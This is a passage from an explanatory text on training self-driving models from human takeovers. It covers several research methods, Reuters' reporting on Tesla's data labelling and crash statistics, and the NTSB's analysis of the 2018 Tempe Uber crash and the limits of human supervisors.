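where s_rec is the recorded path's score and s_alt is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. If the recorded path scores one point more than the alternatives, the loss is 1.31, and if it scores one point less, the loss is 0.31. The "undesirable" label is the same kind that Action Preference Optimization uses, but here it trains a judge of complete paths instead of changing the policy directly.

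This second part teaches the scorer that the recorded path was bad, but not which alternative was good. The scorer has to learn that from ordinary driving and from what humans did after taking over. The second part also treats needless takeovers the same as necessary ones. If drivers often take over needlessly in one kind of situation, such as merging beside a lorry, the scorer will probably learn to mark down good merges.

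The software replaces the recorded target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. This margin is modest, equivalent to a candidate being about 10% more likely than the recorded path to be the right choice by the scorer's estimate, but it ruled out many replacements. The software changed about 34% of the targets in those six seconds with the margin, and about 78% when the researchers removed both restrictions. The model retrained without the restrictions also did worse in testing, succeeding in 79.36% of scenes instead of 81.39%.

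Finally, the researchers retrained only the parts of the driving model that propose and select paths. The car doesn't need to run the scorer, so the update adds no computation while driving. But the update can't improve how the model interprets camera and lidar data. If those earlier stages fail to register a road worker, a better target for the path won't help.

Ren and colleagues tested the scorer separately on 15,202 moments of ordinary expert driving. It picked the candidate closest to the expert's path only 12% of the time. Its choices were 1.56 metres from that path on average over six seconds, compared with 0.33 metres for the best candidate and 5.00 for a random one. The test included no takeovers, so it doesn't measure how well the scorer chooses in the dangerous moments when its choices become training targets.

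### Results in reconstructed traffic

The main test used scenes from takeovers that the researchers had kept out of training. They rebuilt each scene with 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recording as many soft coloured blobs that move over time. Software can then simulate what the cameras and lidar would have detected if the car had taken a different path. A run counted as a success if it passed automated checks, including that the model produced valid output and the car did not hit road users, obstacles or kerbs.

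| | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junctions | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turns across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
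| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The published percentages imply failures in 171 scenes for the deployed model, 145 after direct imitation and 108 with the new method. Imitating the raw takeovers therefore helped despite their faults, but training on better targets from the same recordings removed more than twice as many failures.

Direct imitation made the model worse at handling cut-ins, by five scenes out of 245, and at passing obstacles, by one out of 49. Late or needless takeovers may have spoiled the data, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The new method's overall lead of 37 scenes over direct imitation is much firmer evidence, although the researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs.

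The results also depended heavily on the choice of candidates. With only the 0.5-second shift, success was 75.25%, about the same as for direct imitation. Three shifts gave 75.93% and all five gave 81.48%. The jump from three to five may mean that many drivers corrected the car two seconds or more too late. But success also fell to 78.62% when the researchers made five variants of each plan instead of three, so part of the jump may come from the method's sensitivity to such choices rather than from late corrections.

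Another version trained the driving model to maximise the scorer's output, instead of using the scorer to choose targets, and succeeded 77.34% of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's plans became different from those used to train the scorer. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues' learner moved beyond the early behaviour that was the only training data for its reward network.

In one scene with a pedestrian, the deployed model braked at no more than 2.5 m/s² and hit the person. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, peaking at about 3.8 m/s², and almost stopped before driving on.

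The other road users in these scenes follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the retrained car brakes early, a car behind it can't react and may run into it, which would make the method look worse than it is. The recorded paths can also make the method look better than it is, because a driver who gave way to the human in the recording will still give way to a model that behaves quite differently. The checks listed in the paper also don't include following the route, so a car that waited too long or missed its turn could pass them, even though navigation was the most common reason for a takeover.

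All the scenes come from takeovers, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often the car would fail on an ordinary journey, and they don't show whether the update made routine driving worse. Ren and colleagues propose sending such updates to customers' cars over the air, but they didn't test the retrained model on a road. They note reported improvements in road tests of *World Engine*, another 2026 system, which generates dangerous traffic situations from fleet recordings.

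### Takeovers by a program in a simulator

Most fleet recordings belong to companies. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), four of whom work for a Changan company, say the lack of public takeover data has kept academic researchers from studying the problem. They produced takeovers in the CARLA simulator instead, using PDM-Lite as the expert, a program that reads the exact positions of everything in the simulation. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the model's by more than 0.2.

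TakeAD trains on these takeovers in two stages. In the first, a version of DAgger, the model imitates the expert on a mixture of takeovers and the original demonstrations. The second uses almost the same loss as Predictive Preference Learning, and compares the expert's action with the model's current most likely action. When the two actions are the same, this loss no longer changes the model. Liu and colleagues argue that imitation alone makes good actions more likely but doesn't do enough to suppress bad ones.

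On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult simulated routes, four rounds of TakeAD raised the share of routes that the car finished in time and without a violation from 25.35% to 40.83%. The expert scored 83.49%. After one round, imitation alone gave 29.82%, preferences alone 33.18%, and both together 34.88%. The last two figures differ by about four routes, so this is weak evidence that both stages are needed.

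The experiment also shows why the benchmark's main score is a poor measure of safety. The cloned model often stayed put after stopping, so the researchers added a rule that applies the throttle if the car has been still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. The car then got further but broke more traffic rules. Its driving score, which combines progress with obedience to those rules, rose from 56.28 to 61.82, even though the obedience component fell from 0.77 to 0.67 and the share of fully successful routes hardly changed.

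In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Xiaomi EV, use language to address the moments before a takeover. Their method, TakeVLA, starts from SimLingo, the camera-based model that Zhong and colleagues found prone to collisions. SimLingo generates a short description of what it is about to do and why, and this text influences its path. The same PDM-Lite program takes over for 2.5 seconds if a collision is less than a second away, if the model fails to slow behind another car, or if it gets stuck in traffic.

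Nobody has demonstrated the right action for the second before the takeover, but software can identify what was about to go wrong. It labels that second with a warning, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model learns to produce the warning earlier, and because it already links words to actions, this should make it brake. Training then continues with reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. The reward falls as the car moves away from the expert's path, with a penalty of 30 for each time step in which the car overlaps another road user. The other traffic replays its recorded movements, as in Ren and colleagues' tests.

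After three rounds, TakeVLA completed 73.73% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation, up from SimLingo's 64.84%. The average time to collision with traffic ahead rose by 11.76%, from 7.23 to 8.08 seconds. The researchers added the parts one at a time in a single round:

| | Successful routes | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Takeovers added | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
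| More urgent wording in the takeover labels | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Warnings for the second before a takeover | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Nearly all of the gain in successful routes came from the takeovers. The early warnings mainly gave the car more room. That is useful, but an average over all the traffic ahead can rise because the car keeps further from vehicles that were never a danger. Counting the moments when less than two seconds remained before a collision would measure safety better.

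TakeVLA also shows that takeover data works best when mixed with a larger share of ordinary driving. Performance was best when takeovers made up 20% of the training data, worse at larger shares, and worst with takeovers alone.

The two methods' final scores aren't comparable, because TakeAD started from a much weaker model. Neither method tests the problem that Ren and colleagues set out to solve, because PDM-Lite applies the same rules every time and doesn't get distracted, panic or take over because it is in a hurry. It also has better information than any driver. Gao and colleagues think TakeVLA's safety margin stopped improving after the first round because the expert was reacting to things outside the model's single forward camera view.

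*CoReVLA* (2025) lets human drivers take over in an immersive simulator, which puts nobody in danger. *DTCCL* (2025), a system for autonomous buses, uses each takeover to generate good and bad examples with the surrounding traffic in different positions. Its developers report 48.6% better planning than with direct retraining, which they say overfits the few takeovers available. The updates run without human supervision, so a wrong criterion for good examples could spread to the buses unless someone checks the result.

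### Tesla's data labellers

Tesla uses people to interpret its fleet's recordings, according to a Reuters investigation (2026) based on interviews with nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Hundreds of workers in Utah watch clips from cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance system. They mark good and bad driving and pass problems to engineers. A separate team in Palo Alto, which colleagues called the "trauma team", reviewed near-misses with pedestrians.

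Two of the former employees described clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing and the driver took over at the last second. Direct imitation would copy these late corrections. A labeller could mark the model's failure to slow down as the mistake, and could also mark a takeover as needless, which an automatic record can't do. But Reuters does not describe how Tesla turns the labels into training targets, so its account is evidence that people review takeovers, but not that their labels solve the timing problem.

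The former employees also said the company often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. Training data chosen this way would favour failures that attract attention over the most common or most dangerous ones. Screens in the Utah office showed the number of miles between driver interventions, which one employee said "would go up and down like the stock market". With each update, some behaviours improved and others got worse, and a test made up only of past takeovers could miss such changes.

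Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Each labeller saw only the clips they were assigned, so their accounts can show that certain failures happened but not how often.

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. The figure came from comparing Tesla crashes that set off an airbag with all crashes in the federal data that required a tow truck, many of which are less severe. A researcher at the University of Michigan repeated the calculation for Reuters, using only airbag crashes for both groups, and got a factor of about three. He cautioned that this doesn't make FSD three times safer than a human driver. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all cars in the US, and newer cars of every make have more safety equipment. Drivers also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and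 can switch it off when traffic gets difficult.

Tesla has since removed its older Autopilot system from the figures and now claims a sevenfold difference in crash rates, but it still compares different types of crashes. Even a fair comparison would measure FSD together with the person supervising it. Every successful last-second takeover improves Tesla's crash rate, although it is evidence that the policy would have failed without the driver.

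A letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published by Senator Markey's office (2026), says that Tesla appears to have used misleading and incomplete statistics and that the case exposes gaps in the agency's data. The letter relies on the Reuters investigation, so it shows political concern but does not independently confirm the investigation's findings.

### Who takes the risk

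When Kelly and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a real car, the obstacles existed only in software and a separate safety driver watched the car. In a customer's car, the customer supervises alone, usually without training. Tesla tells FSD users on its website that the system requires "active driver supervision" and doesn't make the car autonomous. The company has often cited such warnings in its defence when sued over serious accidents, so the customer may be blamed when supervision fails.

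Other people share the danger without having agreed to it. Former Tesla employees described incidents in which a car drove into a construction zone and nearly hit workers, and others in which cars nearly hit children. In one of Ren and colleagues' recordings, the car didn't leave enough room around a sanitation worker. If 22% of their 11,162 training segments concerned obstacles, as in the unfiltered recordings, then about 2,500 of them began when a driver didn't trust the car to get past something or someone. The paper doesn't distinguish drivers who were customers from those who were paid safety testers.

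Manufacturers also bear some of the consequences when these systems fail. Tesla lost a $243 million verdict in 2025 over a fatal Florida crash involving Autopilot, and has appealed. NHTSA has four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot, including one into dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Lawsuits and investigations come after the harm, so the driver still has to prevent it at the time.

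This danger comes from letting a model that still needs correction drive on public roads. Training on the recordings doesn't add to it, because the owners would have made the trips whether or not anyone used the data. The danger returns each time an update changes how the car behaves, since drivers who have learned where the old version fails may be watching for the wrong mistakes in the new one.

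A manufacturer can reduce that risk by first running the new version silently in cars that people are driving themselves, and comparing its plans with what the drivers do. As with HIL-UMI's handheld gripper, this can reveal disagreements but not where the new version's own actions would lead. Paid testers could then supervise it before customers do. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin with safety monitors in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely, which is more supervision than a customer using FSD receives.

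## The Tempe crash and the limits of a human supervisor

Learning from takeovers protects people only if the supervisor notices each dangerous mistake in time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the supervisor of a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system noticed the danger too late, and the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

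The car was a test vehicle under human supervision and was not part of an imitation-learning experiment. Its software detected objects, predicted their paths and planned a route around them. But the person in the driver's seat had much the same job as the supervisor in HG-DAgger.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second).

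| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
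| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer round her, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

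The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't infer that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. For 4.4 seconds, the system detected her without treating her as a danger.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

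### Why the car didn't brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software therefore waited one second before responding to an emergency that called for deceleration above 7 m/s², or for deceleration to increase faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the hazard might turn out to be false or the operator might take over, but no sound alerted the operator that the wait had begun. Afterwards, the software braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely, not just to make the impact less severe.

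Removing the wait wouldn't have been enough. If deceleration increases at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its braking switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it.

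### Complacency and company oversight

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

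The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. If a car made a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, a supervisor would have a 93% chance of seeing none in 73 trips. That experience would make the car seem safer than it was.

The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. But the show had started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached public roads, so if complacency was the cause, it had probably built up over earlier shifts rather than during this drive.

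Uber had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

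The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require safety reports from companies testing automated cars and check whether the companies' plans include adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It wanted other states to receive the same advice. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system.

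### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time runs from a hazard or an alert until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.61 seconds for drivers holding a device. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments with repeated takeovers may underestimate how long a surprised driver would take.

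Most of these drivers received an alert, but someone supervising a learner often has to notice the mistake without one. When a study tested drivers both with and without an alert, the alert saved 0.58 seconds on average. An alert depends on a machine detecting that it needs help, which is the weakness of robot gating. Uber's system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

More recent reviews show similar variation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links faster takeovers to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations probably explain part of this, since they are more dangerous and make people react quickly. *Driver Takeovers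 and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also notes that takeover time alone is a poor measure of safety.

Average response times can hide the slowest responses, which are the most likely to cause crashes. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages leave out drivers who never responded and come almost entirely from simulators, so the averages can't establish how much time drivers need to respond safely.

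### The distance a takeover uses up

If a car travels at speed v, the driver takes t seconds to start braking and the brakes slow the car at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

D = v t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a supervisor at 20 metres per second needs 1 second to notice a hazard, 0.75 seconds to decide what to do and 0.5 seconds to reach the brake. The car travels 20, 15 and 10 metres during these stages. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 29 metres, for a total of 74. The split is invented, but it adds up to Zhang and colleagues' average for urgent situations. The same calculation gives these stopping distances:

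| Speed | Alert supervisor (1 s) | Average urgent takeover (2.25 s) | Average with a handheld device (3.61 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 20 m | 34 m | 49 m |
| 45 mph (20 m/s) | 49 m | 74 m | 101 m |
| 67 mph (30 m/s) | 94 m | 132 m | 173 m |

Uber's car came out of the last bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so an operator who began braking after 2.25 seconds could have stopped with about seven metres to spare. With a delay of 3.61 seconds, the car would have travelled 72 metres before braking began.

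Some mistakes happen too fast for anyone to correct them. In the lane from the opening example, if a learner steers sharply enough to accelerate the car sideways at 3 m/s², a wheel crosses the lane line after about 0.75 seconds. After 1.5 seconds the car has moved a full lane to the side, perhaps into oncoming traffic. A supervisor would need to prevent the command or have a machine block it.

A gradual mistake gives the supervisor more time but is harder to recognise. In the same lane-keeping example, the car was only 9 centimetres off centre after one second. A supervisor who started reacting then and took 2.25 seconds would turn the wheel just before the car reached the line. Most people wouldn't see 9 centimetres as a problem, so they would start reacting later. Ren and colleagues, working with production cars, moved the correction earlier in the training data. This can help the next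 policy, but it can't undo a collision that has already happened.

### Fewer mistakes, less attention

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Researchers at Rice and Texas Tech universities measured it in a driving simulator, where participants watched for hazards that an automated car would miss. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that participants' ability to react had fallen by as much as 21% after 40 minutes. Pat DeLucia, one of the researchers, told Rice University (2019) that people may become complacent as they get used to the car driving.

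Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, also found that people in partly automated driving responded more slowly and detected fewer hazards as time passed. Performance can decline when people are busy as well as when they are bored. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants did a driving-like task while responding to targets, and their performance declined within about 12 minutes, especially when the targets came quickly. A learner that makes constant mistakes could therefore wear its supervisor out too.

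Loss of attention can also make a supervisor's corrections worse. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who passively supervise a reliable machine may struggle to understand a failure and choose the right response. A learner trained on takeovers could then copy a poor response, even if the supervisor prevented an accident.

As the earlier example of a supervisor used to smooth runs showed, people can miss more mistakes even as a robot makes fewer. Here is how that might develop over the whole of training, with invented numbers for 1,000 hours of driving at each stage:

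| Stage of training | Dangerous mistakes | Share caught | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 99.5% | 5 |
| Middle | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Late | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Nearly finished | 1 | 40% | 0.6 |

The learner makes a tenth as many mistakes in the middle stage as in the early one, but the supervisor is 20 times as likely to miss each one, so the number missed doubles. That number then falls as the learner improves further, because even a supervisor who catches nothing can't miss more mistakes than the learner makes. The most dangerous period may therefore come when the learner is good enough to be trusted but still makes serious mistakes fairly often. The figures show that this can happen, but how often it does depends on how quickly the supervisor's attention falls as mistakes become rarer, and the simulator studies above don't establish that.

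### What can protect people when attention fails

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. If two supervisors each missed 10% of hazards and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss 1%, but the same uneventful drive may bore them both, which would raise that figure. The second person also has to warn the driver, which takes time, so they are more useful for noticing that the driver is using a phone or that a hazard is developing slowly than for stopping a sudden swerve. The NTSB considered the second operator an important safeguard, but it based that judgement on its analysis of the crash, not on a trial comparing one-person and two-person crews.

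Uber also installed a camera that tracks whether the driver is looking at the road. If they look away for several seconds, a chime sounds and a supervisor receives a report. In the three minutes before the crash, the Tempe operator looked down seven times for at least three seconds each, so this system would probably have revealed the problem on an earlier shift. It is less useful when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else. And if the chime took three seconds to sound, a car at 45 mph would already have travelled 60 metres.

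Breaks may help. Mishler and Chen found that attention declined less when people occasionally switched to a task unrelated to driving. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and required a break after two hours, which is still a long time to watch given that the simulator study found a decline within 40 minutes.

The evidence for independent emergency braking is stronger, because Volvo's simulations and the Thatcham test both used the circumstances of the Tempe crash. Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and made its own system brake immediately even when braking could only reduce the impact. Emergency braking doesn't depend on the supervisor's attention, but it can't deal with every mistake. For example, it may not help a car that has swerved into another lane.

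Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With an average response time in an urgent takeover, this shortens the stopping distance from 74 to 34 metres. If the driver doesn't brake at all, a car at 25 mph hits with less than a third of the energy it would have at 45 mph. Low speeds are one of the few protections that work even when both the supervisor and the software fail, though they limit what a learner can practise.

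Simulation can expose some failures before anyone is at risk. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so success in that scene is weak evidence that the software would handle dangers they hadn't thought of.

Robotaxi trials have moved the supervisor further from the controls. In Tesla's Austin service, which began in 2025, a monitor in the passenger seat can't steer and brake as readily as a driver, and a remote monitor also has to wait for video and commands to travel over a network. These monitors may help a car that is stuck or behaving oddly, but they are poorly placed to prevent a collision one or two seconds away. Waymo's 2026 account of its autonomous driving covers more than 200 million miles without a human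 driver, in which the car itself had to respond to any imminent collision.
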